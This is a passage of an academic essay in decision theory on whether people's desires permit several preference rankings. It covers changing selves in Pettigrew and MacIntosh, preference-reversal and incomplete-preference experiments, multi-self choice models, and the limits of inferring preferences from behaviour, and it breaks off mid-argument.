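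But pain can also impair judgement. Wada, Charland and Bellingham (2018), in *Can women in labor give informed consent to epidural analgesia?*, give reasons to think that severe pain, stress, anxiety and drugs such as opioids may affect a woman's capacity to decide. So the experience that shows her how much the pain matters could also make her give it too much weight. The length of time for which she holds each preference doesn't tell us which effect is stronger. (Whether her doctors should act on her request is a separate question, since people are normally entitled to make decisions about their own bodies even when they misjudge what they want.)

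Her desires may also permit both rankings. She may want to avoid severe pain and want to give birth without drugs, with neither desire clearly outweighing the other. In that case neither her resolution nor her request is a mistake. She has endured hours of pain and will have the epidural anyway, so she might have been better off asking for it earlier. But if she values having tried to do without it, those hours were not simply a loss.

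The case therefore counts against the claim that a preference speaks for the agent because it lasts. Lasting preferences are still usually better evidence of what someone wants, because she has had more occasions to think about them, often in calmer conditions. This evidence can be outweighed when, as in labour, the temporary preference comes from experience she lacked before.

According to Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, the orthodox view attributes poor self-control to a force foreign to the agent, while Andreou argues in more recent work that some cases arise from poor self-management. Andreou's account describes the viewer better if her desires permit both of her rankings. Her wish for a second episode is then as much her own as her wish to finish her work, and she goes without television because she can't rely on herself to keep to either ranking.

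## Lasting changes in what an agent wants

The television viewer's old preferences return within the hour, but people also change their preferences for good. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, but the conservation job leaves her some room to decide things for herself and the police job leaves very little, so she prefers conservation. But she expects that police work would make her value conformity more. Pettigrew cites research by Bardi and colleagues (2014), which suggests that police training changes people's values and doesn't just attract conformists.

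Suppose that Aneri chooses to join the police at 25, and at 50 prefers police work to conservation. Whether her desires have changed depends on how the reversal came about.

### Three ways to reverse a preference

Let police work score 2 for conformity and 0 for self-direction, and let conservation score 1 and 2. If conformity has weight w and self-direction has weight 1 − w, the totals are 2w for police work and 2 − w for conservation. Police work comes first when w is above 2/3. Three different changes could then explain Aneri's reversal:

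- **A new or lost desire.** At 25 conformity weighs 0.55, so conservation leads by 1.45 to 1.1. By 50 she also wants the comradeship of a close team, which only the police offers. If this adds more than 0.35 to police work, her preference reverses. Losing her desire for self-direction would reverse it too.
- **New weights on the same desires.** She wants the same two things at both ages, but the weight of conformity rises from 0.55 to 0.8.
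- **A different permitted ranking.** At both ages her desires permit any weight from 0.5 to 0.8. She uses 0.55 at 25 and 0.8 at 50, though she wants neither thing more or less than before.

Suppose the council offers her the conservation job again when she is 50. If she has acquired a new desire, or if conformity now matters more to her, her desires favour staying in the police, although they favoured conservation at 25. If she has only adopted a different permitted ranking, her desires and their weights are the same as before, so she may take either job, as she could have at 25.

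A change of weight therefore requires a change in which weights her desires allow, not just in the number she uses. At 25 her desires must have ruled out weights above 2/3, and at 50 they must rule out weights below it. Alternatively, only her self-knowledge may have changed. If she wanted comradeship all along and overlooked it, her preference at 25 was a mistake.

### Present desires as the only standard

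On the desire-based view, Aneri's choice at 25 must serve what she wants at 25. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh 2001) defends a similar view against Thomas Nagel, who thought it absurd that a person could have reason to do something she expects to want to undo later. Nagel held that disregarding desires one foresees is irrational because it treats one's future self as less real than one's present self.

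MacIntosh replies that foreseen desires can matter a good deal, but only through present desires. Someone may want her future self's life to go well. She may need to satisfy a later desire to get what she wants now, as when a writer who isn't hungry buys food for tomorrow's working day. A later desire may also get in the way of what she wants now. In one of MacIntosh's examples, a person most wants a demanding career but expects to develop a desire for children that will ruin it. She should train for the less demanding career she ranks second, because otherwise she may end up in the temporary jobs she ranks last.

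This reply doesn't remove the problem that Nagel pointed out. If Aneri cares nothing for her later self, and her later desires neither help nor hinder her present aims, she has no reason to prepare for them. A defender of instrumental rationality has to accept this, because requiring people to care about their future would mean requiring them to have a particular end.

MacIntosh also limits which values a rational agent may acquire. She must keep a value if keeping it makes its object more likely, and replace it if replacing it does. For example, a prisoner who cares only about a shorter sentence must come to value keeping agreements for its own sake if others will help her only then. If neither keeping nor replacing a value makes a difference, as for a collector of peaches once peaches are extinct, she may do either. So if Aneri's preference for conservation helps her get a conservation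 job, she should not exchange it for a police officer's values.

But many lasting changes happen to people as they mature, whether or not their earlier values recommend them. MacIntosh calls such changes non-rational and suggests that the new values then guide choice. In a footnote, though, he wonders whether one should keep serving the last values one held rationally, and he leaves the question open. On the desire-based view, the answer is simpler because present desires set the standard, however they arose. MacIntosh's limits also apply to fewer changes if an agent's desires permit several rankings. Someone who moves between permitted rankings gives up no desire, so she can't be failing an old one.

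### Averaging the utilities of different selves

Pettigrew thinks that Aneri's present values shouldn't automatically decide the matter. He treats her as a group made up of her past, present and possible future selves, with her present self deciding on the group's behalf. She should choose the action a that has the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

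Here s is a possible state of the world, described in enough detail to include what she values at each time. P(s | a) is the probability she now gives to s, supposing she does a. Uᵢ(a, s) is the utility that her self at time i in s assigns to the result of doing a, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights in each state add to 1. Only her present probabilities appear, because Pettigrew thinks a rational person's present beliefs already take account of what she learned earlier. Her present utilities don't take account of her other selves' values in the same way.

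In Pettigrew's example, Aneri currently values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, her later self will value police work at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change. Suppose her past selves have no weight and she is certain about all this.

| | Present self | Later self | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
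| Police | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If α is the weight given to her present self, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), which exceeds 5 when α is below 5/7.

The calculation requires a common scale for the two selves. Each self's preferences between gambles can show the relative sizes of differences in utility, but they don't determine the scale's zero or unit. If we subtract 5 from all the later police officer's utilities, the new numbers represent her preferences just as well, but her 10 becomes 5 and the calculation favors conservation whenever the present self has any weight. One could set a common scale by giving every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, but Pettigrew objects that a person could then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a more horrible worst outcome.

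His own solution is to match intervals. Suppose Aneri now gives unemployment a utility of −4 and running her own nature reserve a utility of 9. She judges that police work will rise in her estimation by as much as it now exceeds unemployment. That difference is 7, so the utility of police work will rise from 3 to 10. She also judges that conservation will fall by as much as it now falls short of running the reserve. That difference is 4, so the utility of conservation will fall from 5 to 1. Two such later values fix the zero and the unit of the later scale.

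Aneri has to make these comparisons at 25, before she has the later values. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often can't know in advance how an experience will change what they care about. Pettigrew replies that Aneri can consider several possible sets of later utilities and give each a probability. This is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on her guesses. If her later utility for police work were 6 instead of 10, police work would win only if her present self's weight were below 1/3. Pettigrew's description of the case fits a 6 better, since he says that police work would suit her later values only "very slightly better" than conservation suits her present ones.

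### What could fix the weights of the selves

Giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future selves can favor adjusting her values to bad circumstances over improving those circumstances. Suppose her past and present selves give their oppressive society a utility of 2. Through activism she could improve it, and all three selves would give the improved society 3. Or she could train herself to approve of the oppression, so that her future self would give the unchanged society 6. The averages are 3 for activism and about 3.3 for learning to approve. Pettigrew finds this intolerable and suggests giving more weight to the present self and to selves with similar values.

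Pettigrew draws here on Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), which argues that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, and that an earlier commitment may bind a later self less when the connections are weak. Pettigrew proposes that an agent likewise has reason to give more weight to another self who shares their memories, beliefs and values.

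Arif Ahmed objected in 2018 that someone who discounts her future in this way can be exploited. As she ages, a different self becomes the present one, so she may pay for an arrangement and later pay to reverse it. Pettigrew replies that this doesn't make her irrational, because no fixed set of preferences would serve her better by the standards of both her earlier and her later self. Thoma's principle Q can likewise excuse a loss that results from a change in desires.

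Past desires raise a separate problem. When he was young, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it. In a passage from 1984 that Pettigrew quotes, Parfit asks whether the desire still gives him a reason to write poems now that he has lost it. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

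Pettigrew answers Brandt with the case of Blandine. For years she wanted to be a musician, and she gave up time with friends to practise and study. Then she lost interest in music and decided to study physics, for which her earlier hard work had qualified her. Pettigrew thinks Blandine owes it to her past selves to give their wishes some weight, just as a student might owe this to a grandmother who made sacrifices for her education. One might object that Blandine, unlike the grandmother, abandoned her wish. Pettigrew replies that her past selves never did, because they still held it when they ceased to exist.

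That reply faces the difficulty Thoma raised for McClennen's argument about cooperation over time. The more the selves resemble separate people, the less clear it is why Blandine should decide as their representative. A debt of gratitude could still give her a moral reason, and Pettigrew says the few constraints he places on weights are closer to moral than to rational requirements. On the desire-based view, the debt affects what she rationally ought to do only if she cares about repaying it.

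Burri's (2022) main objection in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* is this lack of rational constraints. In one example, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once retired he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. The formula supports either choice, depending on the weights. Pettigrew thinks Fernando can reasonably favour his present self and commit the money. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. Weighting her selves by their closeness to her present self favours the portraits, although it seems reasonable to give more weight to her morally better later values.

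Pettigrew can reply that he offers considerations for people to reflect on, not a procedure that settles their choices, and Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. But the concession affects his dispute with MacIntosh, because if Aneri gives her present self a weight of 1, the formula counts only her present values. Unless rationality requires her to give her other selves some weight, Pettigrew has shown only how she can take them into account.

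### How a life seems to the person living it

In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays unmarried she will prefer being married. Bykvist argues that how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant to what she prudentially ought to do. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* adds that what counts is how she feels about her life while she is leading it.

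The difference matters even when both possible selves have the same preference. Suppose that as a married person she would give marriage −2 and single life −5, while as a single person she would give marriage 6 and single life 4. She would prefer marriage in either case. Yet she would dislike her life if she married and like it if she stayed single, so on this principle single life is better for her. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* warns of incoherence if preferences determine what is better for a person while desires determine what is good for her. In this example, marriage would then be better for her even though it was bad for her and single life was good for her.

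By the same principle, Aneri should join the police, because she would value that life at 10 while leading it and a life in conservation at only 5. The activist's case is then an objection again, since she too would be more satisfied if she came to approve of the oppression. A defender of Bykvist can answer that prudence concerns what is good for the person herself, and that she can have other reasons to act. The activist may want a fairer society more than she wants a life that pleases her. This answer makes Bykvist's account more plausible as a theory of prudence, but it also means that the prudent choice can differ from the one that would best serve her present desires.

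### Whether any of the preferences is the true one

An agent's "true preference" at a given time can mean the preference that her desires at that time require, if they require one. If Aneri's desires change permanently between the ages of 25 and 50, she may have a true preference in this sense at each age. Asking which of the two is really hers assumes a further standard, and the obvious standards don't work well.

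Pettigrew's example of Brenda counts against the idea that an agent whose preferences change should act on the ones she held for longest. Brenda has been an atheist all her life, but she converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican. On the way home she has a fatal car accident, and before she dies she asks for a priest. Her religious values are only days old, but it seems perfectly reasonable for her to act on them.

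An average of her utilities at different ages is no better a candidate for her true preferences. Suppose someone's younger self gives three careers 10, 6 and 0, and her older self gives them 0, 6 and 10. With equal weights the averages are 5, 6 and 5, so the middle career ranks highest, though neither self puts it first. That career may be a sensible compromise, but it is odd to say she truly prefers it. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes a wider assessment. We look back on the whole life of someone who has died, and call it prudent if he reconciled the desires he had at different times and satisfied them as well as he could. We can make that judgement without deciding that some of his desires were the true ones.

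Aneri has more reason to follow a ranking that her desires permit at every stage. Suppose that at 25 her desires permit weights on conformity from 0.5 to 0.8, and that a career in the police would change this range to 0.7 to 0.9. Weights from 0.7 to 0.8 are acceptable both before and after the change, and they all rank police work first. If her earlier and later selves both adopt a weight of 0.75 and measure utility on the same scale, their utilities are identical, so it no longer matters how much each self counts. This avoids the problem that Burri raised.

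Even so, the shared ranking is no more Aneri's own at 25 than one that puts conservation first. If she chooses conservation and her desires don't change, they will still permit the ranking that led her to choose it. The case for the shared ranking is stronger when her desires will change whatever she does, as Fernando's will when he retires. By following it, she can make a lasting commitment that serves her current desires and that she will have no reason to reject later. She still needs some reason to care about that, such as a wish to stand by her decisions, because her desires at 25 permit the other ranking just as much.

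## What experiments and choice records reveal about underlying preferences

People in experiments often reverse a preference within minutes because they are asked about it differently, whereas a career may take years to change what Aneri wants. Thoma, arguing from charity, treats such reversals as a sign that people's desires permit several rankings. There are three other explanations. A person's desires may change with the question, one of her answers may be an error that misstates her desires in a predictable direction, or her answers may be noisy, scattering at random around one stable preference.

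### Choosing and matching

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people about two programmes for reducing road deaths in Israel, then about 600 a year. Programme X would cut deaths to 500 for $55 million, and programme Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of the people who chose between the programmes picked X. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who writes that X would match Y at a cost of $40 million must think $55 million is too much for X, so she ranks Y above X. By this measure, only about 4 percent ranked X above Y.

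X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people who chose accepted that rate, while nearly everyone who matched rejected it. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the weight of an attribute depends on the task. The attribute that people consider more important, here lives, counts for more when they choose than when they match.

Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, describes a version in which the same students did both tasks. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 vacation days, and job B paid $36,500 with 5. Most students chose B. Later they named the salary that would make a job with 5 vacation days exactly as good as A. Most gave a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred A to B. Since B offered $5,000 more for ten fewer vacation days, a vacation day was worth less than $500 to these students when they chose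 a job and more than $500 when they named an equivalent salary.

The example comes from Gregory Fischer and colleagues' *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999), which attributes the shift to the goal of each task. To choose, people must tell two options apart, and the most important attribute is a convenient way to do so. Matching requires them to make the options equal, so they attend more evenly to both attributes. In the experiments in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, judgements of how strongly people preferred an option resembled choices, estimates of its value in money resembled matching, and ratings on a scale fell in between.

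It isn't certain that people's weights change. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had participants rate the attractiveness of simple gambles or state a price they would pay for them. The two methods produced different orders, but the theory of shifting weights didn't fit the data. Mellers and her colleagues proposed that the method of asking changes how people combine the information. Either kind of change could produce a new ranking, and the earlier argument for several permitted rankings allowed for both. But an analyst who fits a weight of 0.4 to a person's answers in one task and 0.6 in another hasn't established that any of that person's desires became stronger.

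Changing desires are the least plausible explanation of these reversals. The students would have to care less about vacations whenever they chose, and more whenever they filled in a number. A researcher could test this by alternating the tasks several times. If a student's answer followed the task each time, this explanation would require her desires to change each time too.

It is harder to distinguish mistakes from desires that permit several rankings, since both predict that answers will depend on the task. Showing each student both of her answers would help, because if she then withdraws one, it was probably a mistake. Kim cites a published interview with a participant who recognized that her preferences were inconsistent but refused to change them, apparently because she thought the two tasks had different aims. One interview can't establish how common this attitude is, but we would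 expect it from someone whose desires permit both answers.

### How much of a reversal could be noise

Economists have studied noise most closely in choices between gambles. In a typical experiment, one gamble offers a high chance of a moderate prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Participants choose between them and also state the sure amount each is worth to them. More people favour the safer gamble when they choose than when they state values. Many researchers have inferred from this that people lack stable preferences that such experiments could measure.

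O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that stable preferences can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the participants prefer the safer gamble, choose it 95 percent of the time, and state a higher value for it 55 percent of the time. The other half prefer the riskier gamble, but choose the safer one 45 percent of the time and state a higher value for it 5 percent of the time. Overall, 70 percent of choices and 30 percent of valuations favour the safer gamble, even though each person's preference stays the same and their answers usually reflect it.

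O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of choices and valuations stable preferences could produce, and compared them with the results of 323 earlier experiments. They did the same for 424 experiments in which the same people both chose between gambles and valued them. In 70 to 80 percent of these experiments, choices favoured the safer gamble more often than valuations did. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20 percent of the 323 and 12 percent of the 424 had results that differed from what stable preferences could produce by more than chance would explain.

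O'Donoghue and colleagues got a different result with a more powerful test, which linked each person's choices to her own valuations. They rejected stable preferences in roughly 80 percent of 84 groupings of the data. The test assumes that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, so a rejection may mean only that this assumption is false. People's choices made them look more cautious than their valuations did when the alternative to a sure amount was a gamble with two possible results, but less cautious when the gamble had three. This leaves little support for a general rule that choosing makes people more cautious than valuing.

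Their weakest assumption is only that, whichever option a person really prefers, each method favours it more than half the time. On that assumption, if 4 percent of matching answers for the road-safety programmes favoured X, at most 8 percent of people can really have preferred it. Even if all of them chose X, and everyone else chose it almost half the time, X's share of the choices would be at most 54 percent. The actual share was about two thirds, so random noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the matching task may still cause error by biasing answers in one direction.

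Another test has people adjust one of two options until both seem equally attractive, then choose between them. If only noise affected their choices, they should pick each option about half the time. Slovic reported in 1975 that most people instead chose the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (2020), Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues used the same design for eight medical dilemmas. For instance, participants filled in how many male patients one project must save to be as attractive as a project for female patients. Their later choices between the matched projects were not random either.

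### The option in the middle

People's choices can also shift when the set of options changes. Simonson (1989) proposed in *Choice Based on Reasons* that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option they can best justify. A product should therefore gain buyers when a new alternative makes it the compromise option. Simonson found this effect, and it was stronger among participants who expected to explain their choices to others.

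In 1992, Simonson and Tversky reported an experiment with three cameras, priced at about $170, $240 and $470. Of 106 people who saw only the two cheaper cameras, half chose one and half chose the other. Another 115 people saw all three, and 22 percent chose the cheapest, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive.

If each person had one fixed ranking of the cameras, adding a third camera could not make the middle one more popular. But with groups of this size, the middle camera's rise from 50 to 57 percent could easily be chance. The cheapest camera's fall from 50 to 22 percent is harder to explain. With fixed rankings and similar groups, nearly all the buyers of the most expensive camera would have to be people who ranked the cheapest second and the middle one last. That would be a strange ranking for so many people weighing price against quality.

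Later work supports the effect reasonably well. A 2016 meta-analysis by Nico Neumann, Ulf Böckenholt and Ashish Sinha found a general tendency to avoid extreme options, though its size depended on the products and on how researchers measured it. Some similar findings have held up less well, so we need to know that a reversal happens reliably before asking whether it is rational. Eldar Shafir reported in 1993 that people tend to pick an option with striking strengths and weaknesses when asked to choose one, and also to reject it when asked to reject one. A replication of his eight problems with 1,026 participants found a similar effect in two problems, the opposite effect in two and no effect in four.

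Simonson's result about justification suggests that some people may not be reversing a preference. If someone wants a camera that she can easily defend to her family, she cares whether it is the compromise option, so the third camera changes what she gets by buying the middle one. Researchers could check this by letting people choose in private. If the effect remained, they could tell each buyer that the expensive camera was out of stock and offer her a free exchange. A buyer who wanted to switch, and thought she had been misled, would probably have made an error. If she was content with either camera, her desires may permit both rankings.

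### Saying "I don't know"

Most of these experiments require participants to give an answer, but Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people decline. Their 639 main participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. They also went through the same pairs with only the first two answers available.

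To give participants a reason to answer honestly, Nielsen and Rigotti told them, in the part with four possible answers, that an algorithm would learn from their rankings and use them to choose a gamble on their behalf. The algorithm would ignore any pair for which they said they didn't know. Participants therefore had a reason to rank two gambles when they could and not to guess when they couldn't.

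In all, 39 percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but this was the answer for only about 3 percent of pairs. Several findings suggest that they distinguished it from indifference:

- When a gamble appeared beside an identical one, 93 percent reported indifference and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know.
- Pairs that people could not rank differed more in their payoffs than pairs that they ranked the same.
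- People took 10.5 seconds on average to say they didn't know, 9.7 to report indifference and 8.8 to state a preference, though these differences could be due to chance.
- Of those who had ever said they didn't know, 75 percent explained that they hadn't known which gamble they preferred.

These answers also fitted the theory of incomplete preferences fairly well. If someone can't rank a gamble against a reference gamble, she shouldn't prefer the reference to a third gamble that pays at least as much as the first in both cases and more in one. When participants had a strict preference between the reference and such a third gamble, it agreed with the theory 87 percent of the time. In the reverse test, where the third gamble paid less than the first, it agreed 78 percent of the time.

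The gaps seem to come more from people's desires than from their beliefs. Among participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 percent reported at least one gap, but so did 36 percent of those who were sure. When the experimenters told new participants the exact probability, 37 percent reported at least one gap.

But someone who says she doesn't know may have a preference that she can't identify. Nielsen and Rigotti gave another 200 people some pairs of gambles with hidden payoffs or complicated formulas, and about half answered "I don't know" to the hardest ones. The researchers take this as a sign that people use the answer properly. It also shows that people use it when they just can't work out which gamble is better, so the answer doesn't distinguish incomplete preferences from preferences people have but can't identify.

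Forced choices give weaker evidence of gaps in people's preferences than Nielsen and Rigotti suggest. When participants could no longer say they didn't know, they reversed 14 percent of their earlier strict preferences, and 95 percent of participants reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti describe this as incompleteness that people reveal indirectly. But someone who answered wrongly at random 14 percent of the time would almost certainly reverse at least one of 40 preferences, so the 95 percent figure isn't further evidence of gaps. Reversals were most common in the pairs that other people said they couldn't rank. Hidden gaps could explain this, but so could random error, which should have the most effect when two gambles are nearly equal in value.

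The small-improvement test could help show whether people choose inconsistently between two gambles because they value them almost equally or because their desires permit several rankings. If the values are nearly equal and noise decides the choice, adding a dollar to one gamble should noticeably shift choices towards it. If their desires permit rankings that differ widely over the pair, the dollar should matter much less. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with each person to see the difference.

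Another possibility to rule out is that people leave a choice to chance because they like the randomness itself. For example, a coin toss between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds can protect against an unlucky guess about the unknown odds. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants chose in ways that conflict with a standard model in which preferences are complete and mixing two options with the same sure amount doesn't change their order. In a second experiment, about half of these participants behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked randomizing, and the rest in a way consistent with both explanations. Further experiments ruled out mistakes and regret as explanations of the pattern.

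People also report gaps in their preferences when there is no uncertainty about results. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants chose among riskless options and could select more than one. In one part they had to choose, and in another they were free not to. Models with stable preferences that allowed for ties or gaps explained the choices of nearly 60 percent of participants well, usually with a single best-fitting set of preferences for each person. But a best-fitting set with gaps is compatible with several complete rankings, so this result doesn't support the claim that each person has a unique complete ranking.

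*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced comparisons give a choice made under conflict or indifference the same authority as a decisive judgement. It recommends letting people report indifference, which marks trade-offs where they are flexible, separately from conflict, which marks trade-offs they find morally difficult. For the apartment hunter, it would be more relevant to report conflict over A and C, because permitted rankings that disagree strongly about a pair give her reasons on both sides.

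### Kim on preferences constructed for the problem at hand

Psychologists usually interpret these experiments as showing that people construct preferences when they need them. Kim asks what rationality can require if that is true. He distinguishes stable values, such as wanting wealth or leisure, from the desires about whole outcomes that a person uses in a particular decision. A goal connects the two because it determines which values are relevant and how much each counts.

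Kim gives the example of a poorly trained runner who values both finishing a marathon and staying healthy. These values don't determine whether she should finish with an injury or stop in good health. If her goal is to finish as long as she does no lasting damage, she ranks finishing with temporary pain first, then stopping in good health, then finishing with a permanent injury. If her goal were to finish no matter what, she would have the same values but a different ranking.

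On this account, a student can want money and vacations equally throughout the experiment with job offers, but choose with the goal of saving for the future and match with the goal of travelling. Kim's stable values closely resemble Thoma's desires for features, and Kim says that these values leave preferences indeterminate when they conflict. So if a person's underlying desires consist only of these values, Kim's theory implies that they often permit several rankings. But if a goal is also a desire, the student's desires changed between the two tasks, and they may have permitted only one ranking at each moment.

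Kim also doubts that people could have a single coherent ranking of all outcomes, because a fully described outcome is too complex for anyone to think about and rationality can't demand the impossible. Even everything relevant to a chess move or a free weekend may be too much to consider. He therefore requires preferences to be coherent only within one decision and relative to the goal adopted for it. Kim's point doesn't affect the claim that several complete rankings would express someone's desires equally well, since a ranking can express her desires even if she never thinks of it. But it means that real people can adopt only parts of a ranking.

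But goals can't be the final standard. Suppose Steve compares two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which also guarantees that someone will flog him. If his only goal is to make money, he can be indifferent between them. Kim replies that Steve is rational relative to this goal but irrational to adopt it, because adding pain avoidance to his goal could never leave him worse off by his own standards. Kim's judgement depends on Steve's values, just as the judgement that the apartment hunter shouldn't pay a useless $25 fee depends on her desire for money.

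Kim thinks the students may be rational in each task and in adopting each goal, but that they lack a coherent strategy for evaluating the same jobs. On the desire-based view, that criticism is too strong unless the inconsistency leaves them worse off. When it does, the inconsistency often disappears. Kim cites a 1990 study by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, in which preference reversals disappeared once the experimenters turned them into money pumps. This fits the view that several rankings are permitted, because people with no fixed ranking would have a reason to settle on one when switching lost them money. The reversals could also have been errors, since losing money gives people a reason to check their answers.

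### Finding the motives behind a record of choices

Economists have tried to infer several motives from choices alone. In *Choice, Rationality, and Welfare Measurement* (2007), Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman treat a choice as a compromise between rankings that a person holds at the same time, each representing a motive of a certain strength. The person combines the rankings with a voting rule, such as the points system described earlier, applied only to the options on offer. Green and Hojman show that every pattern of choices fits at least one set of weighted motives, and usually many.

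Suppose the apartment hunter takes A when the agency offers A and C, but takes C when it offers all three apartments. No single ranking explains both choices. Now suppose she has three motives, which rank the apartments by size, view and commute, with strengths s, v and c that add up to 1. When the agency offers only A and C, A gets v + c points and C gets s, so she takes A if s is below 1/2.

When all three are on offer, their points equal the weighted totals worked out earlier, so C comes first if s is above 1/3 and v is below 1/3. Her two choices therefore fit any profile in which size has a strength between 1/3 and 1/2 and the view has a strength below 1/3. In all these profiles size matters more than the view, but the strength of the commute can be anywhere between 1/6 and 2/3. Green and Hojman keep every profile that fits the record and draw only conclusions about the person's welfare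 that hold for all of them. They also allow other motives, which makes the set of profiles larger.

Even if several profiles fit the apartment hunter's two choices, she may have one definite profile that an observer can't identify from so little data. More choices could narrow the range of profiles, but if her desires really left the ranking open, no amount of data would identify a single correct one.

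A model that can explain any pattern of choices predicts nothing unless it is limited in some way. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (2015), Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen limit it by counting the selves, or utility functions, that an explanation uses. They measure irrationality by how often a person's choice changes when an option she would not have chosen is added or removed, and each such change counts as a violation. For a broad class of ways to combine utilities, five selves per violation are almost always enough to explain the choices. Fewer may be enough. Under the points system, the apartment hunter's one violation requires only two motives, size and commute.

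The number of selves therefore measures how complicated an explanation has to be. A model with two selves that correctly predicts hundreds of a person's choices has captured something about how she chooses, unlike a model that needs another five selves every time she surprises the analyst. But even a successful model's selves may not correspond to real desires. A person who decides by counting criteria, as May's students seemed to, might fit a model of three selves without having three desires of those strengths.

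### Comparisons that no frame contradicts

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel do not appeal to hidden motives in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe each choice by the options available and the frame, which includes anything else that may affect the choice, such as the order of the options. They count x as unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame.

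Suppose the agency has one brochure that begins with travel times and another that begins with floor plans. The apartment hunter makes these choices:

| Apartments on offer | Travel times first | Floor plans first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| A and C | A | C |
| B and C | C | C |
| A, B and C | A | C |

Suppose a person never chooses B when A or C is available. Then A and C are each unambiguously chosen over B. But if she sometimes chooses A when C is available and sometimes chooses C when A is available, neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. B is then a poor choice for her whenever she can have A or C, but neither A nor C can be criticized.

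The rankings A ≻ C ≻ B and C ≻ A ≻ B agree on those same comparisons. If her desires permit exactly these two rankings and each brochure prompts one of them, Bernheim and Rangel's rule recovers everything the rankings agree on. But the record would look the same if the floor plans misled her by exaggerating C's size. The rule would then leave A and C unranked even though her desires favour A.

Noise is a more serious problem. If she picks B over A once because she misread an address, the rule no longer ranks A above B. Suppose she chooses between A and B 100 times and slips at random 2 percent of the time. The chance that she never slips is about 13 percent, so a long record will probably leave the two apartments unranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for example by overlooking or forgetting something.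 That evidence has to come from outside the record of choices.

Relying on the rule can also make us overconfident. If both brochures misstated the size of C in the same way, her choices could agree perfectly and still be mistaken. Agreement across frames is good evidence about a person's desires only if the frames don't share a bias.

### Whether there is a rational agent inside

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that behavioural economists tend to treat people as rational agents trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. These economists expect to find consistent preferences once they remove the shell's effects. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this approach preference purification and object that psychology gives no reason to expect such preferences to exist.

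In one example, Joe chooses cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. A second person has the same feelings as Joe but never makes a mistake in reasoning. He could also feel more drawn to whatever is at the front. He knows all the facts about the cake and the fruit, and he can act on the feeling without making a logical error. So removing mistakes in reasoning from Joe's choices may not produce one stable preference.

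Hausman replied that correcting a preference doesn't require an inner agent. If Joe chooses a cake because he falsely believes that it contains no nuts, we can ask what he would prefer if he knew the truth. Bernheim answered in 2021 that he sets aside choices based on a misunderstanding and accepts that the remaining choices may conflict, rather than looking for a hidden consistent ranking. These replies convincingly defend correcting errors, but they don't show that the corrected preferences will agree with each other.

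Both sides can be right if Joe's desires permit several rankings. A choice based on a false belief about nuts is an error by his own standards. But after he has corrected every error, his desires may still permit one ranking with the cake first and another with the fruit first. Preferences can still be wrong in that case, but the criticism shows that correcting them may not leave a single purified ranking.

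### Why behaviour needs help from assumptions

Even a complete record of what someone would choose in every situation doesn't reveal what she wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide an explanation of behaviour into the agent's aims and her method for turning any set of aims into actions. They show that for any behaviour and any set of aims, some such method turns those aims into exactly that behaviour.

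The proof is short. Take a way of deciding that leads to the observed behaviour whatever the agent's aims are. It is compatible with all possible aims, so the behaviour can't rule any of them out. For the apartment hunter, who always takes A when she can, at least three explanations fit:

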